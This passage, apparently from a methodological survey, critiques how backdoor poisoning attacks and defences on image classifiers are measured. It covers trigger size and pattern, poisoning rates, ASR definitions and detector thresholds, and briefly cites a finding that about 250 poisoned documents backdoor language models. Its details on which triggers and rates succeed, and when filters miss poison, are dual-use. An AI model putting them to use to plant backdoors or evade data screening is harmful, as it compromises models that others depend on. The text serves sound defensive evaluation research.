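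Zhou and colleagues suggest that a small patch is more easily lost to cropping and resizing, while an oversized one interferes with the picture instead of serving as a compact shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but three patch sizes are not much evidence for it. In another of their tests, changing only the trigger's pattern moved accuracy by about ten points, more than the six-point gap between the two larger patches. Their task also differs from CIFAR-10 classification, where the ASR kept rising as patch size increased up to 5 by 5.

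### The pattern inside the trigger

Schwarzschild and colleagues also swapped the patches of the label-consistent and hidden-trigger attacks, resizing each to fit. The label-consistent attack normally uses a black-and-white pattern. Its success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger patch, a small block of random colours. Both patches measured 3 by 3 pixels in this test, so a paper that gave only the size would have described them identically.

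The paper doesn't explain the fall of 84 points, but the limit on changes to the training images may be responsible. The limit applies to the patch as well as the distortion, so the patch can change each colour value by at most 16. White pixels make almost any picture slightly brighter, and black pixels make it slightly darker. A medium grey or a mixed colour would brighten dark pictures and darken bright ones, which gives the model no consistent mark to learn.

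The reverse swap lowered the attack's success rate by less. With the black-and-white patch, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 51% of trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues list this as a fall of eight points, but it is 18 points below the 69% they give as the attack's baseline.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared four triggers on three networks pretrained on ImageNet. Their "poison-rate" of 10% is a share of the target class, so it is about 1% of the training set, the measure used here. The low-variance trigger is a full-image pattern made from the directions in which the training images vary least. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over all ten target classes.

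| Trigger | Opacity | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square, fixed position | 1 | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Black square, random position | 1 | 61% | 53% | 43% |
| Sine wave | 0.1 | 90% | 63% | 79% |
| Low-variance pattern | 0.5 | 55% | 6% | 16% |

The sine wave was the best trigger on two of the three networks, despite its low opacity. But on a set of flower photographs, its ASR was 14% to 24%, compared with 33% to 75% for the fixed square. A ranking of triggers from one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

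Further training on clean images reduced every ASR in the CIFAR-10 table to 9% or less. Going by the split that Truong and colleagues describe, they had about 7,600 clean images for this, three times as many as BackdoorBench allows. Because the amount of clean data affects the strength of the defence, any description of a fine-tuning result should give it alongside the poisoning rate.

### Training at one opacity and testing at another

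Most tests use the same trigger for training and testing. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested the Blended attack with every combination of training and test opacity at 10%, 20% and 30%. Models trained at 10% also responded to the stronger triggers, but models trained at 30% did not respond readily to the weaker ones. Chen and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry with face images.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with opacities from 0.01 to 0.4 and varied the strength of the SIG wave from 5 to 40. Stronger test triggers again gave higher ASRs once they exceeded a minimum strength. Models also tolerated a mismatch between training and test strength better at higher poisoning rates. Papers that report an ASR for mismatched triggers therefore need to state the training strength, the test strength and the poisoning rate.

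They also moved the BadNets patch between training and testing. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in one top corner was also activated by a patch in the other top corner, but not by one in either bottom corner. Random horizontal flips during training would produce this pattern, because they move a patch from one top corner to the other. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-100, so flips may not be the full explanation.

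The ASR can be meaningless when a trigger covers the full image at an opacity of 1. The trigger completely replaces the original picture, so all the triggered test images are identical. The model gives them all the same label, so the ASR can only be 0% or 100%. Truong and colleagues found an ASR of 0% for one such trigger.

Full-image triggers at lower but still high opacities sometimes survived retraining on clean data. Truong and colleagues point out that people could easily see such triggers but may not inspect enough of a large dataset to find them.

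### Poisoning rate without a defence

The next table shows how the ASR of three attacks on an undefended PreAct-ResNet18 changes with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues recorded these numbers while studying how models memorise poisoned images.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | BadNets | Blended | Sample-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.1% | 93.3% | 35.7% |
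| 1% | 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% | 73.4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.7% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

Blended needs far fewer poisoned images than BadNets or the sample-specific attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its attack success rate (ASR) is close to that of BadNets at 10%. At 0.1%, BadNets and the sample-specific attack do not produce a working backdoor.

The minimum number of poisoned images also depends on the implementation. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 for their BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, while 250 (0.5% of the training set) give an ASR of only 50% here. The trigger's colours, the network and the image augmentation could all contribute to the difference. The strength of "BadNets at 0.5%" can therefore vary widely between papers.

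Near the minimum poisoning rate an attack needs, its ASR can rise sharply. On VGG-19, WaNet had an ASR of 4% at a 5% poisoning rate and 89% at 10%. Activation Clustering filters the training data and trains a new model on the rest. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the 5% version, the ASR rose to 37%. The retraining probably caused this increase, rather than the filtering, because WaNet's attacker normally controls training and the defence replaces that training with its own.

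From the lowest poisoning rate in the table to the highest, clean accuracy falls by only 2.3 points for BadNets, 0.3 for Blended and 1.0 for the sample-specific attack. A defender who checks only clean accuracy would have trouble noticing even 5,000 poisoned images.

### Poisoning rate with a defence

Several defences work better when more of the training data is poisoned. The table compares the ASR on PreAct-ResNet18 at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, using figures from the full CIFAR-10 results of Wu and colleagues, rounded to whole percentages.

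| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89 → 95 | 4 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 76 → 86 | 69 → 92 |
| Blended | 100 → 100 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 12 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 99 → 100 | 99 → 100 |
| Label-consistent | 100 → 100 | 96 → 11 | 4 → 7 | 5 → 5 | 99 → 0 | 97 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
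| SIG | 97 → 98 | 96 → 2 | 97 → 98 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 93 → 95 | 96 → 92 |
| Low-frequency | 98 → 99 | 94 → 78 | 98 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 98 → 0 | 95 → 98 | 97 → 99 |
| Sample-specific | 95 → 98 | 87 → 75 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 93 → 96 | 93 → 91 |
| Input-aware | 90 → 98 | 89 → 2 | 90 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 93 → 90 | 92 → 89 | 84 → 90 |
| WaNet | 86 → 90 | 31 → 17 | 86 → 8 | 1 → 0 | 95 → 0 | 89 → 97 | 84 → 90 |
| Average | 94 → 97 | 75 → 35 | 59 → 27 | 3 → 1 | 48 → 11 | 92 → 95 | 90 → 94 |

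Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% halves the average ASR after fine-tuning and after Neural Cleanse, but slightly raises it for the two methods that filter the training set. A table that reported only the 10% rate would make fine-tuning look like a good defence against SIG, even though it looks worthless at 5%.

One exception is Fine-Pruning, which left BadNets with an ASR of 17% at the lower poisoning rate and 57% at the higher one. Some of the zero ASRs also came with a large loss of clean accuracy. At 5% poisoning, Anti-Backdoor Learning removed SIG and Blended but left clean accuracies of only 46% and 66%.

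Wu and colleagues repeated their tests of all five poisoning rates with five random seeds, and the overall trends held. The main exceptions were Neural Cleanse, whose detection was unstable, and Anti-Backdoor Learning, whose results sometimes varied a lot at low poisoning rates.

Wu and colleagues explain why fine-tuning removes the backdoor better at a higher poisoning rate by how well the backdoored model already fits the clean data. Fine-tuning changes a model very little if it already classifies nearly all of that data correctly, so the backdoor survives, whereas more mistakes lead to larger weight changes that disrupt the backdoor. In their example, the label-consistent attack, the model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate but only 92% at 10%, and its neurons' activations changed much more at the higher rate.

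Their example is a special case, though, because a label-consistent attack at a 10% poisoning rate leaves no unpoisoned airplanes in the training set. Airplanes make up a tenth of a balanced sample, so misclassifying them would account for nearly all the mistakes. The explanation is less convincing for the input-aware attack. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 89% at one poisoning rate and 2% at the other, even though clean test accuracy before the defence differed by less than one percentage point.

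Neural Cleanse also retrains on clean data, and Wu and colleagues explain its results the same way. Their results suggest that whether it detects the backdoor matters more. At a 5% poisoning rate, Neural Cleanse left five of the eight models essentially unchanged because it failed to flag them. At 10% it missed only two. The three extra detections (low-frequency, input-aware and WaNet) account for the whole improvement in its average.

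**Anti-Backdoor Learning** works only if poisoned images have a lower loss than clean ones early in training. For the label-consistent attack, the 500 images it isolated were all clean at a 5% poisoning rate and all poisoned at 10%. At 5%, it therefore unlearned clean images and left the backdoor in place.

Wu and colleagues counted how often a model classified a training image correctly after one pass through the data and wrongly after the next. In many cases, poisoned images switched this way more often than clean ones at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, but less often at 5% and 10%. A defence that relies on the model learning poisoned images quickly and firmly will work less well when there are few of them.

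**Adversarial Neuron Pruning** deletes more neurons at higher poisoning rates if its threshold is fixed. Against SIG at a threshold of 0.2, it deleted 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%. After pruning, poisoned images still formed a tight group in the model's features at 5%, but not at 10%. In the table, however, the ASR for SIG is close to zero at both rates. The table's results probably come from the stopping rule based on clean accuracy, so the better repair at 10% may be partly due to the fixed threshold.

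Wu and colleagues found that filters generally get worse as the poisoning rate rises, because there are more poisoned images to miss.

### When poison outnumbers the clean images

Filters have a second difficulty at high poisoning rates because poisoned images can outnumber clean ones under the target label. Suppose an attacker draws the poisoned images evenly from all ten CIFAR-10 classes and labels them "airplane". At a rate of 10%, the attacker alters 500 images in each class, including 500 airplanes. The label "airplane" then covers 4,500 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones.

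For $K$ equally large classes and a poisoning rate $\epsilon$, the poisoned share of the target label is

$$q = \frac{K\epsilon}{1 + (K-1)\epsilon}.$$

| Poisoning rate | Clean images with the target label | Poisoned images | Poisoned share | Spectral Signatures score, poisoned ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,995 | 50 | 1.0% | 9,980 |
| 0.5% | 4,975 | 250 | 4.8% | 396 |
| 1% | 4,950 | 500 | 9.2% | 98 |
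| 5% | 4,750 | 2,500 | 34.5% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 5,000 | 52.6% | 0.81 |

The last column needs some explanation. Spectral Signatures scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along one direction. Suppose that this direction runs exactly from the clean images to the poisoned ones, and that each group sits at a single point. The average lies closer to the larger group. If the groups are a distance $d$ apart, a poisoned image is $(1-q)d$ from the average and a clean one is $qd$, so the ratio of their scores is

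$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^2.$$

At a 1% poisoning rate, the poisoned images have much higher scores than the clean airplanes. At 10%, the clean airplanes have higher scores, so the filter removes them first. The enormous ratios at the lowest rates are misleading because real images vary within each group, and with only 50 poisoned images, the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the trigger.

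Activation Clustering, as Wu and colleagues describe it, treats the smaller of two clusters as poison, so it has the same problem at high poisoning rates. At 10% poisoning, a perfect split would make it discard the 4,500 ordinary airplanes and keep the 5,000 triggered images. The size test can also fail at 5%, where the target label splits about 66 to 34, because clean classes sometimes split 70 to 30.

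The class arithmetic is a good reason to distrust filter results at 10%, but it doesn't explain all of the failures. If Activation Clustering had removed every ordinary airplane at 10%, clean accuracy should have dropped by around ten points. For BadNets it dropped by only 2.5, so the clusters evidently did not match the split between poisoned images and ordinary airplanes. The method also left an ASR of 76% on BadNets at 5%, where poisoned images are still the minority.

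Anti-Backdoor Learning has trouble at low poisoning rates because it always isolates 500 images on CIFAR-10. At a rate of 10%, all 500 can be poisoned, but at 0.1% there are only 50 poisoned images, so at least 450 of the isolated images are clean even if the ranking is perfect.

Among the images with the target label, poisoned images outnumber clean ones once the poisoning rate exceeds $1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This threshold is 9.1% for CIFAR-10, about 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.5% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. At a 10% rate on CIFAR-100, 92% of the images with the target label are poisoned. Wu and colleagues avoided such a large majority on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, by keeping the rate at 0.1%, where the two groups are almost equal in size. Using the same poisoning rate on every dataset therefore tests filters under very different conditions.

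For clean-label attacks, the poisoned share of the target class is $K\epsilon$, because these attacks add no images from other classes. On CIFAR-10, this is 10% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 50% at a rate of 5%.

### Which images the attacker poisons

Two attacks with the same trigger and poisoning rate can still differ in strength. Most researchers choose the images to poison at random, and Wu and colleagues note that the ASR often varies considerably between runs of the same attack.

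To study this, they trained a clean model and used its predictions to choose the images. They compared random selection with three alternatives:

- images whose true label received the least confidence;
- images with the most uncertain predictions overall, measured by entropy;
- images with the smallest gap between the two most likely labels.

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which images to poison, using BadNets, Blended, the low-frequency attack and the sample-specific attack on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. At a 1% poisoning rate, random selection and the smallest-gap rule generally gave higher ASRs than the other two. At 10%, most of the four performed about equally well. No rule was reliably better than random selection, and Wu and colleagues call the search for one an open problem. A comparison of defences at a low rate should use the same poisoned images for every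 defence and repeat the test with several random selections.

Results also depend on which classes the poisoned images come from. Truong and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images fixed and drew them from either one class or all classes except the target. With the sine trigger on CIFAR-10, using all the non-target classes instead of one raised the average ASR from 58% to 97% on ResNet-50, from 27% to 73% on NasNet and from 40% to 85% on NasNet-Mobile. They suggest that the model learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image. If the test images came from all nine non-target classes in both cases, part of the gap may only show that a backdoor learned on one class doesn't fully carry over to the others.

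### Rate or number of images

Papers usually give the amount of poison as a percentage, but an attacker has to place a certain number of images. The two measures are interchangeable on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where 1% is always 500 images, but not across datasets of different sizes.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by keeping the poisoning rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. For contrast, the table includes the convex polytope attack, which has no trigger and is designed to make the model misclassify one particular image.

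| Training images | Poisoned images | Label-consistent, success | Hidden-trigger, success | Convex polytope, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6% | 26% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 50% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4% | 56% | 76% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% | 55% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% | 43% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% | 26% |

With 1% of the training images poisoned, the label-consistent attack almost always fails on a training set of 5,000 images but almost always succeeds on one of 50,000. The convex polytope attack becomes less successful as the training set grows, and the ranking of the two attacks reverses. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone does not allow a fair comparison. However, their test can't establish that the number of poisoned images causes these changes, because the number of clean images grew at the same time.

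In BackdoorBench, BadNets with a poisoning rate of 0.1% had an ASR of 75.9% on ImageNet and 1.2% on CIFAR-10. That rate means roughly 1,300 poisoned images on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, and 50 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a rate of 1%, or 500 images, to reach a similar ASR of 74.7%. The number of poisoned images predicts these results much better than the rate does, although the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes.

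There is similar evidence from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoors and training procedures in that study have little in common with those on CIFAR-10, so the number 250 does not apply there.

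Both figures also help judge whether an attack is realistic. For each CIFAR-10 class, Schwarzschild and colleagues counted how many of the first 100 Google Images results came from the same source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14. An attacker who controlled one website could therefore poison perhaps a tenth of one class, which is 1% of a ten-class dataset but 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 classes. A dirty-label attack at 10% of CIFAR-10 requires as many poisoned images as there are airplanes in the training set.

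## Calculating an attack success rate that can be compared

The attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on which test images researchers count, how they train the model and how they combine several runs. Two researchers can therefore publish different ASRs even when they use the same attack, trigger, number of poisoned images and defence.

### Which test images count

Suppose a defence has repaired a CIFAR-10 model almost completely, and the tester adds the trigger to all 10,000 test images. The model assigns the target label to 90 of the 9,000 images from the other classes and to 930 of the 1,000 images from the target class. If the tester leaves out the target class, the ASR is 90/9,000, or 1%. If the tester includes it, the ASR is 1,020/10,000, or 10.2%, although 930 of those 1,020 labels are correct.

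For $K$ equally large classes, the two figures are related by

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{ASR} + \frac{a}{K},$$

where $a$ is the share of triggered target-class images that the model assigns to the target label. The choice makes little difference before the repair. If the undefended ASR is 95% and $a$ is 99%, counting everything gives 95.4%. But the fall in ASR is then 85 percentage points instead of 94.

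A clean model scores about 10% when images from the target class are included, as in the TrojanZoo results. When they are excluded, a model that misclassifies 7% of images scores about 0.8%, if its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. A score far below 10% with those images included is a sign that the model no longer recognises the target class.

Written definitions of ASR often leave unclear whether to count images that already belong to the target class. *BackdoorBench* defines ASR as the accuracy of poisoned samples "to the target class", and *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) is no more specific. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue count poisoned samples "mistakenly classified to the target class". The word "mistakenly" suggests that they leave out images whose true label is the target, but they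 don't say so.

Published results are sometimes enough to work out whether a benchmark counts images from the target class. BackdoorBench includes Decoupling-based Backdoor Defence, which trains most of the network without labels so that the trigger does not become tied to the target label. The defence failed on VGG-19, and several of the resulting models gave nearly every image the same label. Wu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 11.11% for some of them. A model that always predicts the same non-target class gets this score when the target class is left out, because it is right on 1,000 of the 9,000 remaining images. With the target class included, it would score 10%, which confirms that BackdoorBench leaves that class out.

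In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) define ASR as the share of triggered samples "misclassified as the target label". They probably measured it by drawing 1,000 random test images and removing the target class, which would leave about 900 images for CIFAR-10 and 990 for CIFAR-100. Of the 80 CIFAR-10 ASRs they report for defended models, 77 match a whole number of images out of 910, to two decimal places, and the other three are off by 0.01 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 ASRs suggest a total of 988 images.

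The clean accuracies of the defended models are consistent with scores on the same 910 images, and they too seem to leave out the target class. If so, a defence could ruin accuracy on that class without lowering its reported clean accuracy. The percentages for undefended models on CIFAR-10 look like scores on 1,000 images, so the figures before and after a defence may not cover the same classes.

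### What "10% poisoned" means

A poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 images if it is a share of the training set, but 500 if it is a share of the target class. In BackdoorBench, BadNets had an ASR of 95% with 5,000 poisoned images and 75% with 500, so a reader who mistakes the second measure for the first may expect a much stronger attack than the researchers ran.

Confusion over the poisoning rate is most likely with clean-label attacks, where the size of the target class limits the attacker. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue define the rate as a share of the training set and use 0.1 for four attacks. For a clean-label attack they give 0.25, adding in brackets that this is 2.5% of the whole training set. The 0.25 must therefore be a share of the target class, or 1,250 of its 5,000 images. Read as a share of the training set, it would mean poisoning 12,500 images, more than the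 class contains.

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) uses the symbol $\epsilon$ for two different amounts of poison. Its all-to-one attack, which makes the model classify images from all other classes as one target class, poisons $\epsilon/9$ percent of each non-target class. Its all-to-all attack, which makes the model classify images from each class as a different class, poisons $\epsilon$ percent of every class. At $\epsilon = 10$, the all-to-one attack uses 500 poisoned images and the all-to-all attack uses 5,000.

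Some attacks also alter images that the poisoning rate doesn't count. Pu and colleagues list WaNet with a "poison ratio" of 5% and a "cover rate" of 5%. Cover images carry the trigger or a similar change but keep their correct labels, which trains the model to respond more selectively. If both rates are shares of the training set, the attacker alters 5,000 images, twice the number counted in the poisoning rate.

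On datasets with many classes, clean-label and dirty-label attacks can't always be tested at the same poisoning rate, because a clean-label attack usually poisons images from only one class. An entire class is 1% of CIFAR-100, so if a CIFAR-100 table lists a clean-label attack at 5%, the figure is probably a share of the class. Abad and colleagues tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack, at three poisoning rates and their other attacks at five. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they could not match the other attacks' rates even by poisoning a whole class.

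### The network and its training

The next table shows BackdoorBench's ASRs without a defense for five of its eight attacks, all on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. The second column gives the accuracy of BackdoorBench's model trained without an attack. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no attack | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | Sample-specific | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
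| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.9 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| VGG-19 | 91.4 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 92 | 89 |
| DenseNet-161 | 86.8 | 90 | 99 | 78 | 84 | 74 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.4 | 93 | 99 | 99 | 85 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 64.7 | 10 | 88 | 2 | 24 | 8 |

Four of these attacks fail or barely work on EfficientNet-B3. The network's clean accuracy is also very low, which Wu and colleagues attribute to training every model from scratch without further refinements.

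EfficientNet-B3 can learn these backdoors if it is trained differently. Decoupling-based Backdoor Defence, which replaces the ordinary training with its own, raised the ASR of BadNets on this network from 10% to 94% and that of the sample-specific attack from 24% to 99%. The attack failures in the table are therefore due at least partly to the training recipe.

The apparent benefit of a defence also depends on the network. Fine-tuning on clean images cut the ASR of BadNets to 1% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 3% on MobileNetV3-Large, but only to 25% on VGG-19 and 33% on DenseNet-161. Neural Cleanse cut the ASR to between 1% and 3% on all four networks. Reconstructing the trigger therefore helps a lot on VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 but adds almost nothing on PreAct-ResNet18.

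Starting weights can matter too. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with BadNets, once from random weights and once from weights learned on ImageNet. The features of the poisoned images formed a fairly separate group in the pretrained model but were mixed with those of the clean images in the randomly initialized one. The evidence is one two-dimensional plot per model, but it gives a reason to expect that a filter that looks for a separate group would do better on pretrained networks.

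#### Epochs, augmentation and checkpoints

A model can learn the backdoor long before it has finished learning the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues added a shallow two-layer branch to a small WideResNet and tested it under five attacks. During the first epochs (passes through the training data), the shallow branch had a higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the deep one. Stopping training early may therefore leave a model that classifies ordinary images poorly but has a working backdoor.

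Papers also differ in how they alter the training images, so training for the same number of epochs does not make two recipes equivalent. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue trained for 100 epochs with random crops, flips and cutout, which blanks out a random part of the picture and can hide a small trigger. BackdoorBench also trains for 100 epochs, but its 2022 paper describes no augmentation.

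Attack setups also differ in who controls the training. At a 5% poisoning rate, WaNet had an undefended ASR of 51% on ResNet-18 in Pu and colleagues' test and 86% on PreAct-ResNet18 in BackdoorBench. Pu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't interfere with training, while BackdoorBench lets the WaNet attacker control it. This probably explains much of the gap, although the networks also differ slightly.

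Finally, the researcher has to choose which saved version of the model to test. A simple option is to decide in advance to use the last epoch. A defender could also choose by accuracy on trusted clean images, as with a method's settings, but not by ASR. If the ASR moves between 2% and 12% during the last ten epochs, a researcher who picks the lowest value reports 2%, even though a defender would have had no way to find that version.

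### Averaging over runs

When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with five seeds, the results depended on whether the "very unstable" detection step of Neural Cleanse flagged the model. The repair reduced the ASR sharply in the runs where it did, but the ASR stayed high in the rest.

An average hides this pattern. Suppose that Neural Cleanse flags the model in three runs and repairs it to an ASR of 1%, but misses the backdoor in the other two and leaves it at 99%. The mean is

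$$\frac{3 \times 1\% + 2 \times 99\%}{5} = 40.2\%.$$

The repair either removed the backdoor or did nothing, so no run came near the mean of 40%. A reader who saw only the mean might think the repair weakens every backdoor by more than half. The standard deviation of 54 points shows that something is wrong, but "40 ± 54" describes a range that starts below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. The median is 1%, which hides the two failures.

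It is more informative to report that the method flagged three of five models, and that the ASR was 1% in those three after repair and 99% in the two it missed. The reader can then see that the method needs better detection rather than better repair. Five runs are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The section on scoring detectors describes the larger model pools needed for that.

A success cut-off can make an average ASR more misleading. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reports means and standard deviations over three runs and counts a defence as successful if it brings the ASR below 20%. If a tester applied this cut-off to a mean, a method that reduced the ASR to 1% on nine models but left it at 99% on the tenth would pass with a mean of 10.8%. The tester should apply the cut-off to each run and report how many passed.

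Averages over attacks can also hide large differences. In BackdoorBench, the average attack success rate after Neural Cleanse is 27% at a 10% poisoning rate, but six of the eight models are at 8% or less and the other two are at 98% or more.

In BackdoorBench's repeated tests, the randomness came from both the models' starting weights and the methods themselves, so the results can't show whether Neural Cleanse would change its verdict on a single model if the search started from a different mask. To find out, a researcher could train five backdoored models and run the search three times on each, from a different mask each time. Verdicts that differ on the same model would suggest that the search is the cause, while verdicts that differ only between models would suggest that the training is.

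### Reading the ASR with both accuracies

The broken VGG-19 models show that an ASR means little without the model's clean accuracy. In all eight tests at a 10% poisoning rate, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defence produced a model with a clean accuracy of 10%. Five of these models labelled every image as the target class, which gave an ASR of 100%. The other three gave every image a single label other than the target, so their ASR was 0%. A table that listed only ASRs would make the defence appear to have failed completely in five tests and worked perfectly in three, although all eight models had broken in the same way.

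Less extreme damage to clean accuracy is easier to miss. Pu and colleagues tested channel Lipschitzness pruning, which removes parts of the network that react unusually strongly to small changes in their input. On CIFAR-10 it cut the ASR of BadNets from 95.2% to 0.55%, but left clean accuracy at only 34%. This still counts as a success under the 20% cut-off they use.

An ASR of exactly zero also needs checking. Pu and colleagues' method has an ASR of 0.00% against four of five attacks on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 83% to 86%. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, a model that misclassified 15% of 910 images would assign the target label to about 15 of them. The method may have made the model never predict the target label. The method treats an image as clean if a deliberately backdoored model misclassifies it, so it could discard many genuine target-class images along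 with the poisoned ones. The accuracy on the target class would show whether this happened, but the published accuracies seem to leave that class out.

Robust accuracy often has a ceiling below 100%. A cartoon blended over a photograph can make the photograph harder to recognise even for a model without a backdoor. After Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of Blended to 2% on VGG-19, the model classified 86% of clean images correctly but only 74% of triggered ones. Part of that gap may come from the cartoon itself. Running a clean model on the same triggered images would give both the ceiling for robust accuracy and the ASR to expect without a backdoor.

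Comparisons across datasets need the same control. In the 2024 version of BackdoorBench, the share of triggered images that received neither the target label nor their true label was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by German traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues point out that the number of classes increases in the same order. But a clean PreAct-ResNet18 classifies only 58% of Tiny ImageNet correctly, so many of those images would have received a wrong label even without a backdoor. The traffic signs are better evidence that the number of classes matters, because a clean model classifies 98% of them correctly.

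The abbreviations can also cause mistakes. "BA" stands for benign accuracy (clean accuracy) in the paper by Zhu and colleagues, but for backdoor accuracy (robust accuracy) in the paper by Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) calls robust accuracy "PACC".

If the defence can refuse to classify an image, the accuracies need another adjustment. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue plant a second, harmless backdoor that suppresses the attacker's. They also reject any image whose label changes when they add their own trigger, a small black patch. They report the share of triggered images that the model either rejects or classifies correctly, and the share of clean images that it accepts and classifies correctly. The second figure prevents a defence from scoring well by rejecting everything.

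### Final ASR or fall in ASR

Someone about to use a repaired model needs to know the final ASR, which measures how often the trigger still works. The drop from the undefended ASR is more useful for judging how much the defence contributed, especially when the attacks initially differed in strength.

Suppose that one defence cuts an ASR from 95% to 5%, and another, in a different paper, from 50% to 5%. The remaining risk is the same, but the first defence had a stronger backdoor to remove. The falls of 90 and 45 points make the second defence look only half as good, although it had no chance to achieve a fall of 90. A fairer measure divides the fall by the largest fall that a complete repair could produce:

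$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}$ is the score of a clean model on the same triggered images. If that score is 0.8%, the first defence removed 96% of the backdoor's effect and the second 91%.

This share also depends much less on the denominator. In the example at the start of this section, the final ASR was 1% or 10.2%, depending on whether target-class images were counted. If the clean and repaired models recognise the target class equally well, the share removed is 99.8% either way.

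A measure of how much a defence lowers ASR should allow negative values, because some defences make the backdoor stronger. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate counts any rise in ASR as no change. Decoupling-based Backdoor Defence raised the ASR of BadNets on EfficientNet-B3 from 10% to 94% and lowered clean accuracy by three points, but its defence effectiveness rate is 0.485, just below the 0.5 for doing nothing. Its robust improvement rate is also 0.485, even though robust accuracy dropped from 56% to 4%.

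The share removed becomes meaningless when the undefended ASR is close to the clean model's, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A comparison of repairs should therefore leave out models whose backdoor never worked.

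## Scoring detectors: model pools, thresholds and false alarms

A detector's score over a pool of clean and backdoored models consists of a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{backdoored models flagged}}{\text{all backdoored models}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{clean models flagged}}{\text{all clean models}}.$$

Both rates depend on the threshold, so the tester has to fix it before seeing results on the test pool. Yang and colleagues show how much the choice can matter by running BTI-DBF with a low cutoff and with the highest possible one. At the low cutoff, it wrongly flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model. The highest cutoff reduced false alarms to 60%, but correct detections of BadNets fell from 72% to 12%. On German traffic signs, BTI-DBF flagged every clean model at both cutoffs. A tester who tried many cutoffs and reported only the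 best would describe a detector that no defender could have set up. If a method has no published threshold, the tester can choose one on a separate set of models.

### When the detector names the wrong label

A detector can flag a backdoored model but identify the wrong target label, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure. With the low cutoff, BTI-DBF presumably flagged every CIFAR-10 model, clean or backdoored. Yet it scored only 4% on the label-consistent attack and 6% on Bpp, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing the label. Both scores would have been 100% if any flag had counted as a success.

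The looser rule is reasonable for a customer who will reject any flagged model. Someone who plans to repair the model needs the right label, because unlearning with a trigger for the wrong label may leave the backdoor in place. Papers differ in which rule they use, so a results table should include the rule and, ideally, the counts under both.

### AUROC

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which researchers also use for input filters such as STRIP, measures how well a detector ranks models without choosing a threshold. Suppose that the $P$ backdoored models have suspicion scores $s_i$ and the $N$ clean models have scores $r_j$. For Neural Cleanse, the score is the model's anomaly index. Then

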